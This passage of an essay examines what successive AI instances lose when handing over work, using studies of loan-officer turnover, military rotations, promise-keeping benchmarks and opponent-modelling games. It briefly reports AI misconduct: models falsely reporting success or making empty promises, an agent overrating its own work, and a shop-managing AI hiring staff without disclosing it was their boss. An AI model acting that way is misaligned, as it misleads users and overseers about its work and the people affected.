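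Cowan and colleagues' distinction between cheap and expensive codification doesn't help here, because the makers had nothing to codify. The knowledge was embodied in their process, but nobody had discovered it yet. Raw records of the materials used might have helped an investigator more than a summary by the best expert, who would have left out whatever seemed irrelevant. The successors eventually understood the material better than the makers had.

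The $69 million is a poor measure of what the lost knowledge was worth, because bad management caused part of the trouble. GAO also found that NNSA drew up a strategy to reduce the risk of delays but failed to carry it out effectively.

### Asking the holder

Interviewing an expert is an obvious way to recover unsaid knowledge, because a newcomer's questions show her what she has forgotten to explain. The builders of expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, tried this on a large scale. Lundvall cites their experience as evidence that turning expertise into information for others is difficult and costly, and that it changes the content.

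AI can now conduct the interviews. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built an agent that tries to reconstruct the description of a data table by questioning a company's employees. It starts with someone at the bottom of the hierarchy. After each answer, it updates and critiques its description, then decides what to ask next. If an employee mentions a colleague who may know more, the agent questions that colleague.

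A language model played the 20 to 200 employees of each simulated company. One employee initially knew everything about the table, and individual facts then spread to the others according to a model of infection. In 820 of 864 runs, the agent's final description mentioned every column of the table. In the rest, it mentioned about 77 percent on average. The agent often found this information without meeting the employee who knew everything, whom it reached in only 14 percent of the runs with 200 employees.

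Mentioning a column is an easy standard to meet, though, and the agent somewhat overrated its work. It gave its final descriptions an average of 7.4 out of 10, but only 6.7 when it could compare them with the original. More importantly, Zuin and colleagues had put every fact into the simulated employees' instructions as text, so the experiment tested whether an agent can find scattered facts that somebody could state on request, not whether questions can draw out a skill or a cause that nobody has noticed.

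A relay of AI instances could use interviews more easily than most organisations. Retired staff move away and forget, but a developer can keep the predecessor's session open while the successor reads the handoff note and asks about whatever is unclear. This should work well for the clerk's 21 days, but it will work less well where the successor doesn't know there is anything to ask, and two instances of the same model may find the same things too obvious to mention.

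### The saxophone lesson

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gives the best-known argument that notes cannot replace experience for AI. He asks readers to imagine a saxophone teacher who gives each pupil one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the pupil away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next pupil, who has never touched a saxophone, reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. When he fails, the teacher improves the instructions for the pupil after him.

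Patel thought that no pupil would ever learn to play this way, however good the instructions became, and that users had no other way to teach a language model. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to help with his podcast, with tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. Their work was mediocre and, unlike his human editors, they never improved. He expected this to keep AI from replacing most white-collar workers until models could learn on the job.

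The comparison is unfair to AI in two ways. Playing the saxophone is largely a somatic skill that needs trained lips, lungs and fingers, which an AI instance doesn't have. Patel's pupils are also complete beginners, whereas a successor instance has all its predecessor's general skill. A closer comparison would be a band that hires a different professional saxophonist every night and gives each one the previous player's notes, which could include where the singer likes to slow down and which solo to cut short. The band could play the concert, though it would probably sound worse than one with a permanent member.

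Patel's examples from his own work are stronger evidence than the thought experiment. When he wrote essays with a model, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs or so were bad, and he rewrote them himself. After that the model began to make good suggestions, but its grasp of his taste disappeared when the session ended. He also found that after compaction, Claude Code often undid an improvement that had taken a lot of work to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

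The reason for the improvement was lost only because it went unsaid, since it would have fitted into a sentence. Patel's taste is harder to put into words, and he may not fully understand it himself. His experience was with the models of mid-2025. Today's models are much better and often keep notes between sessions, so the summaries may have improved, but a new instance still lacks its predecessor's practice.

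In a reply, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay, including the value of learning on the job. He disagreed with Patel's view that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely, differs fundamentally from human learning. He argued that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that developers could train a model on the same signals. He thought a fairly simple training loop could probably have handled Patel's podcasting tasks.

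Greenblatt thought AI models were worse than people at two parts of this process. They judged their own success less reliably, especially when training rewarded them for a favourable verdict, and they learned less from each attempt. He saw both as differences of degree that were already shrinking.

Greenblatt's reply leaves the case against notes largely intact, because he proposes bypassing them by training what an instance has learned into the model's weights. The two weaknesses he names would be particularly awkward in a campaign, where there is little to learn from and much of it is ambiguous. The wind-farm company gets one committee vote, and a polite letter from the officer may mean that the last move worked or that she has given up arguing.

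### What an AI instance knows without saying

Sundaresan (2026) applies Collins's classification directly to AI in *Hivemind*, a design for letting employees' AI assistants exchange what they have learned from their users. Sundaresan argues that an assistant's memory holds only the traces of people's tacit knowledge that surface while they work with it, so it can begin to approximate relational knowledge but can't capture somatic or collective knowledge. Sundaresan built a prototype but didn't test this claim, which concerns what an AI can record of human knowledge and doesn't cover what an instance itself knows without saying.

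Such an instance certainly has unsaid knowledge. Like a person, it leaves things out of its notes because they seem obvious or because it misjudges what its successor will need.

An AI agent has no body, so it has no somatic knowledge in Collins's sense. It may still have knowledge that it can use but not describe. The model that learned Patel's taste from four rewritten paragraphs may be an example. A simple test would give one new instance the predecessor's written description of his taste and another the four paragraphs. If the second made better suggestions, the predecessor had probably learned something that it failed to put into words.

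The same test shows how AI differs from the saxophone player. She can't hand over her hours of practice, but most of an instance's experience is already text that a successor can read. If the same model reads the same material in the same order, it should end up in nearly the same state. A predecessor that can't describe the lawyer's style can attach five of his letters. This doesn't work when the experience was never text, as with the officer's voice on the phone if the harness keeps only a transcript, or when the examples don't fit in the context window.

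Collective knowledge is less of a problem than Collins's theory might suggest. Language is one of its clearest cases. No grammar book contains everything a fluent speaker knows, yet language models learned to write fluently from examples. Collins argued around 2011 that we should not speak of machines as having knowledge, because they don't share our social life. Whether or not this counts as knowledge, every new instance starts with a good sense of what is rude or presumptuous in general. It lacks a sense of local norms, such as how much persistence a particular committee will tolerate.

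Knowledge that nobody has worked out is the hardest to pass on, and a relay may leave more of it undiscovered than a single long-lived agent would. Suppose the lawyer's two threats to go to court, each dropped after the offer of a site visit, came in sessions 31 and 88. An agent present both times might notice that the threats are a way of getting a site visit. In a relay, a different instance saw each threat. Each may have recorded its own episode perfectly, but neither could have told an interviewer about the pattern. The evidence is in the full record, but a later instance has to compare the two episodes to find the pattern.

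## Relationships with particular people

The instance that starts session 200 can read a file and learn that the planning officer confides in the system, but she still decides whether to confide in that instance.

Part of a working relationship is knowing facts about the other person, such as that she leaves long emails until Friday. Another part is her trust, which here began when the system corrected the noise figures before she noticed the error. The rest is shared expectations and debts. The system may have promised her a revised map by the 14th, she has done it favours, and both sides expect no surprises just before a committee meeting.

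Only the facts belong entirely to the side handing over. The trust belongs to her, and she can withdraw it. Both sides have expectations and debts, so she will hold the system to its promise about the map even if the new instance doesn't know about that promise.

When a person leaves a job, all of this is at risk at once. Banks are a good place to measure the damage because they record who dealt with each client and whether the client paid.

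### When a loan officer goes away

Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, used the records of BancoEstado, Chile's largest lender to small businesses. Its micro-credit division serves firms with sales below $110,000 a year. A central department assigns each client a risk category from hard data, but the loan officer estimates how much the client can afford to repay, partly by visiting the business. That estimate depends heavily on what the client is willing to mention. In a World Bank post with the same title, Schoar points out that borrowers are unlikely to tell a stranger about medical bills, alimony or relatives who need money.

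New clients at a branch go to whichever officer is free and usually stay with her. Drexler and Schoar followed 187,000 clients and 480 officers month by month from 2006 to 2008. They compared each client's borrowing and repayment while the officer was away and at other times, allowing for changes that affected all clients in a given month.

In an ordinary month, about 6 percent of clients took out a new loan from the bank. When their officer was away, this fell by 1.18 percentage points, or a fifth. Clients applied for 13 percent fewer loans, and the bank's approval rate dropped by 5 points from about 88 percent. Among clients who had been paying on time, the chance of missing a payment rose by 0.87 points from 4 percent.

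The drop in approvals fits the bank having lost facts about its clients. The missing applications and late payments were on the clients' side and look more like a loss of trust or loyalty. But officers also advise clients on when to borrow and visit those who fall behind. The average officer had 339 active clients, so a stand-in may have had less time to do either.

Drexler and Schoar then separated the absences by cause. An officer who falls seriously ill can't brief anyone. One who goes on maternity leave has months to prepare. One who resigns gives a few weeks' notice and has a reason to cooperate, because the job market is small and she wants to keep her reputation. A dismissed officer has no such reason. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with an asterisk marking those that are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

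| Cause of absence | Officers | New loan from the bank | New loan from another bank | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickness | 32 | −1.19 | +2.15 | +0.95 |
| Maternity leave | 33 | −1.03 | +0.21* | +0.76 |
| Dismissal | 26 | −1.77 | −1.13* | +0.92 |
| Resignation | 15 | −0.67* | −0.30* | +1.16 |

Drexler and Schoar conclude that turnover does less harm when the bank can foresee it or when the departing officer has a reason to pass on what she knows. Consistent with this, clients of officers who fell sick moved to other banks, which were willing to lend to them, while clients of officers who resigned or went on maternity leave stayed.

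Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Lending fell almost as much during maternity leave as during sickness, and applications rose in the month before the leave began. Officers seem to have arranged loans for their clients in advance, which covers the gap without passing on the relationship. Lending seemed to fall less after resignations than after sickness, but that result rests on 15 people, too few to establish a difference. Missed payments rose at least as much after resignations as after the other absences. The replacement may therefore have learned from a briefing whom to lend to, but clients still paid her late.

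When an officer fell ill, clients who had been with her for longer suffered no more than newer clients did. Perhaps much of what an officer and a client gain from knowing each other comes early, but this result is not conclusive because the bank's records went back at most five years.

### One caller or several

An officer who left in Chile took both her knowledge and her clients' trust with her, so the study can't fully separate their effects. Schoar's *The Personal Side of Relationship Banking* describes a randomised trial that isolated the clients' side of the relationship. The trial ran from 2007 to 2009 with 1,319 small-business accounts at ICICI, then India's largest commercial bank.

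In J-PAL's *Relationship Banking in India*, 320 borrowers had one assigned relationship manager, who phoned every two weeks to ask whether they needed help with the loan. Another 339 got the same calls, but from a manager the bank picked at random each time. A further 324 got only a reminder before a payment fell due, and 336 got the bank's usual text messages. The managers had no say in lending decisions and gathered no information for them, so any effect had to come from how borrowers responded to the contact.

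Regular calls reduced late payment whether borrowers had one manager or a rotating team. Both groups had about 0.1 fewer late spells than the comparison group, a large drop when the average was 0.22. Among borrowers who were ever late, both groups were more than 20 percentage points less likely to be late again. Schoar found no significant difference between having one manager and having several.

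This result offers only limited support for a relay, because the trial did not compare one familiar person with a stream of strangers. The rotating team had only three members at a time, so a borrower who heard from one of them every fortnight soon knew them all. Assigned managers also left, and only one of the six stayed throughout. Only 186 borrowers were ever late, so the trial could easily have missed a modest advantage for a single manager.

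An assigned manager may have helped borrowers keep up with their loan payments. Borrowers with an assigned manager first fell behind 35 days later than the comparison group, a statistically significant delay. The delay for borrowers with a team was 23 days and was not statistically significant. Those with an assigned manager were also slightly more likely to answer the phone, but J-PAL reports that they were no more satisfied with their loans.

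For routine contact, regular attention seems to matter more than having the same person each time. The trial is weaker evidence about information shared in confidence, because a manager asking about a missing bank statement needs far less trust than someone hearing a planning officer's off-the-record remarks.

### The case for changing the person

Long relationships can also hide bad lending decisions. When BancoEstado dismissed an officer, the approval rate for her long-standing clients fell by almost 10 percentage points more than the rate for her newer ones. Drexler and Schoar suspect that weak officers had kept renewing old clients' loans to cover up bad decisions. In those cases, losing the relationship was probably good for the bank.

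*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studies this problem at a multinational bank in Argentina. Each loan officer managed a set of firms and rated their risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5. Bad news about a firm reflected badly on the officer who had been managing it. The bank's rules recommended moving each firm to a new officer after three years, so officers could predict when a successor would review their work. The paper compares the officers' ratings with those that other banks gave the same firms.

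Over the first two years of a relationship, the officer's ratings became too optimistic and less useful for predicting default. By the end of the second year, firms rated 2 defaulted no more often than firms rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. In the third year, as rotation approached, the ratings became accurate again, and the gap in default rates between the two grades rose to 28 percentage points. The same change appeared among officers who ended up keeping their firms, so expecting a successor was enough to produce it. Computer-calculated ratings based on financial data did not follow this pattern.

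Officers had good reason to report bad news themselves. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year lost about 15 percent of the firms she managed, but the damage was two to four times as large if her successor exposed the bad news. A new officer could downgrade a firm in her first six months without harming her career.

An AI instance has no career to protect, so this result doesn't carry over directly. The wind-farm company could still benefit from a second opinion. If one agent had told the director for months that the planning officer supported the project, someone else should check whether she still does. But a successor that knows her only through its predecessor's optimistic notes is not an independent check, whereas the new officers in Argentina dealt with the firms themselves. Frequent rotation also loses knowledge, which is the usual complaint about one-year tours in war.

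### The same name every morning

Chilean borrowers could see that their loan officer had gone, but the planning officer might never notice a handoff, because each instance writes from the same account under the same name. If the instances run on the same model, they also have much the same manner without needing notes about it. She trusts the name she deals with, so her trust can last through 199 handoffs in a way that trust in a human officer cannot.

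A human replacement can say they are new and ask what their predecessor agreed, and most people will make allowances. The officer won't make allowances for a new instance that carries on under the old name, because she assumes it remembers. If it asks a question she answered in April, she may conclude that it is careless or that it never listened. The company could tell her that the system works from notes and may need reminding. She would trust it a little less at first, but she could then correct gaps before they did any harm.

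In *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, Ru (2026) proposes that people judge whether a changed AI is still the same agent by whether they recognise it, whether it behaves as usual, and whether it still has its history with them. A shared name and style make an agent recognisable and its behaviour familiar, but its history with a person depends on memory. Ru's framework is a set of conjectures to test, and it concerns robots that live with people for years. One short-term experiment that Ru cites found that an agent's memory of past interactions could affect how competent people thought it was, but did not by itself convince them that it was the same agent in a different body.

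The evidence from real users comes mostly from companion apps, where people talk to an AI as a friend or partner. After an update to the app Replika, companions that had taken part in sexual roleplay began to reply "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) attributes users' distress to a perceived break in the companion's identity, although its name was the same. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) compares such events across platforms and distinguishes technical continuity (the service is still available) from relational continuity (users can carry on with the companion they know). Expressions of loneliness, stress and depression rose more after events that broke relational continuity.

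A planning officer isn't in love with the applicant's software, so she would probably react far more mildly. But companies replace their models every few months, so an eight-month campaign may well have to change models midway. An unannounced switch might turn a brief, dry correspondent into a chatty one overnight, and she might wonder who is now writing to her.

No published experiment seems to have compared how outsiders deal over several months with one continuous agent and with a series of agents sharing one name. Such a study could measure whether people notice the handoffs, how much they confide, and how they react when they learn of the handoffs. Without it, the claim that a shared persona preserves trust is plausible but untested.

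### Promises that nobody keeps

A promise to another person creates an obligation even if no instance records it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises that an AI cannot keep, such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that will not run again until the user writes. They sent several models 293 requests that could prompt such promises. Four small open models, with no suitable tools and no information about when they would run, made an empty promise or falsely reported success in 45.9 percent of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, did so in 4.4 percent.

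Even with suitable tools, all the models sometimes promised to do something later without making the tool call to arrange it. This mistake is particularly damaging in a relay, because the instance that promised the officer a revised map has ended by the 14th. Unless it set a reminder or left a note, its successor has no reason to think of the map.

The system also needs to remember who has the right to cancel a promise, as well as the promise itself. If the company's engineer remarks that nobody needs the revised map any more, the system still owes it to the planning officer. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested this in a simulated workplace chat. An assistant promised an employee that it would do something once a condition was met, such as book a room when the agenda was final. In some runs that employee cancelled the request, in others a colleague,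 a manager or a bot tried to, and in some nobody did.

When nobody had cancelled a promise, six models still dropped it in 8 to 64 percent of runs, although one badly specified task accounts for some of this. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83 percent of runs when a colleague with no right to cancel it told the model directly not to bother. Smaller models often made the opposite mistake of acknowledging a valid cancellation and then doing the task anyway. These runs were all single conversations of at most 29 steps, with no handoff.

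Wei and colleagues found that it helped a good deal to let five of the models keep a ledger of their promises, listing whom they owed each one to and whether it still stood. The ledger reduced how often one model carried out cancelled promises from 67 percent of runs to 6 percent. But without a rule about who may cancel, the models recorded invalid cancellations as valid in 42 to 85 percent of cases. GPT-6 Luna handled 83 percent of cases correctly with both the ledger and a one-paragraph rule, compared with 49 percent with the rule alone.

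Agents can easily pass on a ledger, but any errors in it get passed on too. If an entry wrongly reads "map: cancelled", the next instance will not send the map. To catch the mistake, it would need to see who cancelled, which is why Wei and colleagues recommend recording that too.

### What agents remember about working with someone

*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can remember how to work with one particular person. It contains 3,065 simulated relationships between a user and an assistant, averaging about 17 sessions each. Besides facts about the user, the model has to remember how to behave towards them, which methods the two have settled on, and what has happened between them.

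After each session, the model sees only that session's conversation, decides what to store, and then updates its earlier memories. At the end, it answers questions using up to 16 stored entries that it selects itself. An instance writing notes for its successor is in a similar position. For comparison, Tao and colleagues gave the models the correct memories directly.

Given the correct memories, the 20 models answered 79 to 96 percent of questions correctly. With memories they stored themselves, the average fell to 48 percent for the 16 open models and 57 percent for the four proprietary ones, and the best model reached 75 percent. The models were much better at using memories than at creating them. A typical model ended up with about 75 entries, compared with an average of 324 in the human-checked annotations, and around four-fifths of its deletions were wrong.

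The models did worst on shared events, such as favours, apologies and half-promises, which matter for relationships. On a score that combines accuracy and completeness, they got about 50 percent for rules about the assistant's role and working methods (which people tend to state outright), 25 percent for facts about the user, and 16 percent for shared events. A successor might know that the officer likes a phone call first but not that she did the company a favour in May.

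The test may exaggerate the problem for a real campaign, because language models wrote all the conversations, the test leaves out the newest models of late 2026, and the models it includes could not go back to the original sessions. But it is also too easy in one way, because its users want the assistant to remember their wishes and often spell them out, which a planning officer has no reason to do for an applicant.

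In trials of AI-run shops, agents have dealt with real people for months, but the trials had no control groups. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices. Anthropic reported that in the first phase, staff talked Claudius into giving discounts and free goods, and it did not reliably learn from this even when it agreed that the discounts were unwise. In the second phase, it had software for tracking customers, a tool for setting reminders, and fixed procedures for new requests, which Anthropic compares to "institutional memory". Loss-making weeks became rare.

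The records don't explain all of the improvement, because newer models arrived at the same time and customers were growing tired of haggling. Claudius was also still easy to fool. During a vote on a name for its AI manager, one employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a colleague's suggestion. Anthropic suspects that many of these failures came from training the model to be helpful. If so, a better memory of each customer would not have prevented them.

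Luna, an AI that manages a San Francisco shop for the startup Andon Labs, hired two people without telling them up front in their interviews that an AI would be their only boss, and forgot to schedule anyone for opening day (SFist, 2026). It also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it for months, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Andon Labs stepped in and told Luna to look up its own rules. Luna then dismissed the worker. The worker had reason to think that nobody minded the lateness, and an instance could not have learned this from the policy alone.

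## Models of an opponent

An opponent model is a set of expectations about how a particular adversary will act and respond to others' moves. For example, the wind-farm company expects the residents' lawyer to drop a threat of court action when it offers a site visit. People build such models in any long contest, such as a weekly poker game or a yearly pay negotiation with the same union.

These expectations are less reliable once written down than the clerk's rule about deadlines. The rule comes from somebody who knows it, but nobody will tell the company when the lawyer is bluffing. It has to infer this from his wording, how soon he follows up, and which points he returns to. A note that calls his threats bluffs leaves out most of those observations, so the successor can't tell whether the conclusion is based on two threats or twenty, or what a serious threat would look like.

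Unlike a deadline, the lawyer also reacts to what the company does with its model of him. If the company offers a site visit after every threat, he may learn that threats work and make more of them. If it starts to ignore him, he may go to court to be taken seriously. The expectation held in the early months partly because of how the company behaved then, and a note about the lawyer is likely to leave that behaviour out.

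The opponent also has a model of the company, which is why he pads his letters to draw out long answers. A new agent that knows his habits, but not what he has learned about the company's habits, will write another long answer. He has been on the case from the start, so if one agent sees through a trick and doesn't record it, he can try it again on the next agent.

Even a predecessor may not have worked out what its opponent expects. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses a computer program fitted to each kind of player to describe how people and several AI models played a repeated game with three possible moves. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 won more often than the others, apparently because they tracked how an opponent's next move depended on earlier ones, while people tracked only how often the opponent chose each move. But neither people nor models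 took account of the opponent's predictions about them, and all had trouble beating programs that adapted to their play. Newer models may do better, but if they don't, even the best handoff note would leave out what the opponent expects the agent to do.

### One year at a time

The best-known human case is the one-year tour of duty, in which an army replaces its people every year while the war continues. John Paul Vann, one of the first American army advisers in Vietnam, later said that the United States had gained "one year's experience twelve times over" there rather than twelve years' experience. Sopko (2018), in *Afghanistan*, a speech at the Army War College, quoted Vann and said he had often heard people describe the war in Afghanistan the same way. John Sopko, who then headed the office of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which audited American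 spending on rebuilding the country, called the yearly loss of institutional memory an "annual lobotomy".

Most American soldiers and civilians in Afghanistan served for less than a year. According to SIGAR's *Staffing the Mission* (2024), new advisers to the Afghan forces generally needed several months to win their counterparts' trust, which often left only six to nine months of effective work. Officials who supervised contracts could take three or four months to learn the details of a single contract. From 2003 to 2009, eight National Guard units took turns running the Afghan army's training, and incoming units could not build on what earlier ones had learned.

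Predecessors and successors often had little time together. As late as 2017, the US military had no standard procedure to make sure departing staff could hand over their work, and police advisers frequently had little or no contact with the people before or after them. As a result, some advisers contradicted what their predecessors had told the same Afghan officers, while others repeated the same advice. Army Times' *Why 20 years wasn't enough to train the Afghan army to win* (2023) describes new units teaching the same small-arms tactics as the last group of Americans, which helped keep the Afghan forces at a junior level.

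SIGAR's *What We Need to Learn* (2021) reports that in 2013, new staff at the command that equipped the Afghan forces requested $195.2 million for military cargo trucks without knowing that the White House had already approved an identical request from their predecessors. They bought the trucks although the Afghan government did not need them. In 2016, another new group requested ammunition that their predecessors had already judged unnecessary.

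A shared list of orders and decisions would probably have prevented both mistakes, so they are poor examples of knowledge that is hard to hand over. SIGAR's evidence is also mostly about projects and allies, and only indirectly about the Taliban, because SIGAR audited reconstruction.

Some of what is lost when personnel rotate concerns the opponent's reactions. SIGAR describes how American-funded projects strengthened local power brokers and left other Afghans out. Those left out often turned to the Taliban, who used their support to divide communities that the Americans were trying to win over. An officer who approved a project and went home before it was finished would have had little chance to see this. Jason Dempsey, a former adviser to the Afghan border police, argued in 2015 that the rotations kept military leaders from ever gaining more than a superficial understanding of the political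 environment they were trying to shape.

Writing the lessons down was not enough to preserve them. Sopko's *Afghanistan Reconstruction* reports that SIGAR's staff found a 1988 study of earlier American aid to Afghanistan, commissioned by the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Many of its lessons were still relevant, but SIGAR could find nobody at USAID or the State Department who knew of it. SIGAR recommends that departing staff write detailed exit memos, and that agencies keep these in a searchable database and require replacements to read them. USAID already had a process for such memos but did not make them mandatory.

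### Was it the turnover?

Turnover was only one of many problems in Afghanistan, so it is hard to know how much of the failure it caused. Many advisers also arrived without suitable training. At one session of a half-day course in the country, only 5 of the 26 new advisers had previously attended an adviser training centre. Some police advisers watched television shows such as "Cops" and "NCIS" to learn basic policing. Keeping untrained advisers in place for three years may only have prolonged the bad advice.

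Successive administrations also changed troop levels and withdrawal dates, and pressure on officials to spend money quickly contributed to the truck purchase. Many civilians rarely left the embassy compound, so a second year would have taught them little about Afghans. SIGAR concludes that short tours did harm, but that it is unclear whether longer ones would have solved the problem. It also concludes that even the best staff cannot make up for a weak strategy or unachievable goals. Its findings rely heavily on interviews and individual cases, and it does not compare similar units on long and short tours.

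Comparing commanders within one war would remove some of these difficulties. Pentagon analysts examined the question in a January 1968 article, "Experience in Command vs. Battle Deaths". Thayer (1975) reprinted it in *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*, along with a rebuttal that the American military command in Vietnam wrote two months later.

Such a comparison can't easily isolate the effect of knowing the enemy. Over several months, a commander also gets to know the ground and his own soldiers, and becomes better at commanding. Superiors may send experienced officers to harder areas, and officers may take fewer risks as their departure approaches. Little research seems to exist on performance by month of tour, and separating these effects would require records of who faced which opponent and when.

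### AI players with notes on their opponents

Games make it easier to measure what an opponent model is worth, because researchers can control how the opponent plays and count the results. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, ran an experiment that closely resembles a relay of instances. An AI player meets the same opponent in several games but remembers nothing from one game to the next. A second model, the note-writer, reads the latest game and the previous note, then writes a new note for the player:

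new note = G(latest game, previous note)

Cai and colleagues trained a note-writer, MemoPilot (denoted G), which writes notes of at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. They rewarded each note according to how well the player did in the next game, then tested MemoPilot against opponents whose strategies had not appeared in its training.

The games were rock-paper-scissors, in matches of six rounds, and a form of poker. The rock-paper-scissors score is rounds won minus rounds lost, and the poker score is chips won or lost. The player and its opponents all ran on Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model. The table shows average scores per game over five games.

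| What the player received | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| Complete history of earlier games | 0.02 | −1.22 |
| Notes from the same note-writer before training | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| A true description of the opponent's strategy | 0.75 | −0.48 |
| A counter-strategy written by experienced human players | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Notes from the trained note-writer | 3.28 | 2.03 |

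A player that had an accurate description of its opponent's strategy still lost chips at poker. It did better with instructions on how to beat that strategy, and better still with MemoPilot's notes. Cai and colleagues attribute part of MemoPilot's advantage to revising the notes after every game, whereas the human players wrote their plan once. A note about the residents' lawyer might therefore be more useful to the successor if it included instructions for dealing with his padded letters as well as a description of them.

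How much a note helped also depended on the model reading it. Notes from Gemini 3.0 Flash, which had no special training for the task, barely improved the small model's poker. With a much larger player, Qwen3-235B, they raised the average from −1.46 to 1.16, close to the 1.31 it reached with MemoPilot's notes. Today's models are stronger than any of these, so a specially trained note-writer may help them less.

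Cai and colleagues also tested a condition in which the player spent five games against one opponent and then faced another while still using its old notes. In rock-paper-scissors, it averaged 2.56 against the new opponent, compared with 3.28 when it started with no notes and 5.22 when it had already played five games against that opponent. The outdated opponent model hurt the player's results at first, while a correct one improved them greatly.

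The result was different in poker, where the player scored 2.03 when it started without notes, 3.26 with notes on the wrong opponent, and 3.58 with notes on the right one. Earlier games against a different opponent therefore gave about four-fifths of the benefit of earlier games against the same one. Much of what the notes contained was probably general advice on playing well, which a capable successor in a campaign would already have from its training.

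The notes also became less useful against opponents that kept changing. The poker score fell from 2.03 against a steady opponent to 1.76 when the opponent changed every five games and 1.21 when it changed every two. Against an opponent that kept its own notes, the score was 1.25. All these scores are far above the −1.36 of a player without notes. Cai and colleagues explain that MemoPilot waits for evidence to build up to avoid overreacting to one unusual game, so it is slow to detect when an opponent deliberately reverses its strategy.

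The games favour note-taking in some ways. Each opponent followed a written strategy, so there was a pattern to find, and every game ended with a clear score. The lawyer may have no fixed strategy, and the company may not learn for months whether a reply worked. MemoPilot also practised on many opponents before the test. A company in a single planning dispute could do that only in simulation.

### Keeping the model current

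Other game-playing systems store opponent models in ways that could make them easier to correct. *SAGE* (2026) keeps one belief based on the opponent's whole history and another based on recent games. If the two diverge, the opponent may have changed. For the lawyer, the first belief might be that he usually drops his threats, and the second that he has just hired a barrister.

In *TradeWar* (2026), a simulation of trade negotiations, agents revise their profiles of one another after seeing whether deals go through, so a profile reflects what a partner did as well as what it promised. A partner that fails to deliver can get a lower reliability rating, which steers the agent towards other partners in later rounds. *SOM* (2026) explicitly models which circumstances influence an opponent's decisions and uses the model to predict the opponent's next move. It outperformed other methods in several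 multi-agent environments. An explicit model of causes could also help a successor. If it knew that the lawyer drops his threats when his clients run short of money, it would know that a successful fundraiser might change his behaviour.

A successor could also practise before it faces the real opponent. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) has a model read the history of a negotiation, summarise how the other side behaves and then play that side. The company could try a draft letter on a lawyer simulated this way. The simulation would be least reliable for moves nobody had tried on the real lawyer, since the record has no example of how he responds to them.

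A player can influence what an opponent learns as well as predict his moves. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trains an agent in simple repeated games against opponents that update their strategies between episodes. The agent carries a running summary of both sides' moves from one episode to the next. In the planning dispute, the company might want the lawyer to learn that threats gain him nothing, so every instance would have to refuse to reward them. If one successor didn't know about the plan and offered a site visit, the lawyer would learn that persistence works. The handoff note therefore has to include what the company is trying to teach him.

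All of these systems play games or bargain in simulations. There seems to be no published experiment in which AI instances passed on a model of a human opponent over several months, so the evidence on how accurate such a model stays over time comes from opponents far simpler than a lawyer.

### Fresh eyes

A successor that doesn't inherit its predecessor's model of the opponent also doesn't inherit the mistakes in that model. If the predecessor decided in the second month that the lawyer was bluffing, it may have read every later letter as another bluff. A successor without that assumption may notice that the latest letter names a court and a date. Similarly, the rock-paper-scissors player with notes on the wrong opponent would have done better with no notes.

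The rotations in Afghanistan provide some support for this. A senior American official told SIGAR that each new unit began by saying the job would be difficult, reported progress halfway through, and left believing it had turned a corner. Its replacement looked at the same situation and again said it would be difficult. If that account is typical, the newcomers were more realistic than the people they replaced, much as new loan officers in Argentina were more willing to report bad news about a firm. But each unit had reason to show results before it left, so short tours may have caused some of the optimism that the next unit corrected.

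Newcomers also threw out ideas that were worth keeping. Many units wanted to do things their own way, and the former ambassador Ronald Neumann saw an American tendency to arrive and redesign everything. The security analyst Jonathan Schroden recalled that nobody listened to the few civilian advisers who had been at NATO's headquarters in Kabul for seven years or more. When they explained why a promising idea was harder than it looked, newcomers took this for pessimism. Experience had made these advisers more cautious, which is evidence against the assumption that people who stay become complacent.

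A successor AI instance may bring a less fresh view than a human replacement, because it is often the same model as its predecessor, whereas a new officer brings a different career and temperament. Given the same first letters, the successor may well jump to the same conclusion about the lawyer. A different model or a person would be a more independent check.

The company can get a second opinion without discarding the first. It could give a new instance the lawyer's letters but not the existing opponent model, ask it to predict his next move, and compare its prediction with that of the instance handling the case. A company with one long-lived agent could do the same, so the value of a second opinion is a reason to consult a new instance from time to time, but only a weak reason to replace the agent every day.

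## Local conventions, and what routines and files preserve

What an instance learns about the planning office's habits should stay true for longer than what it learns about the residents' lawyer, because the office isn't trying to outwit the company. Many of these habits, such as how the clerk counts 21 days, can also be written down in one line.

A line like that can give a successor the location of something, such as the lay-by next to the church. It can give the rule, which is that applicants photograph the ridge from there. Or it can give the reason for the rule: earlier applicants used the lay-by, and committee members like to compare the pictures.

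Knowing the reason for the rule matters only when something changes. If roadworks closed the lay-by, an instance that knew only the rule might wait for the road to reopen, or take the picture from the nearest convenient field. An instance that knew the reason would look for a spot where the ridge appears at the same size and angle as in the old pictures. It would also know to drop the rule if the members lost interest in comparing the pictures.

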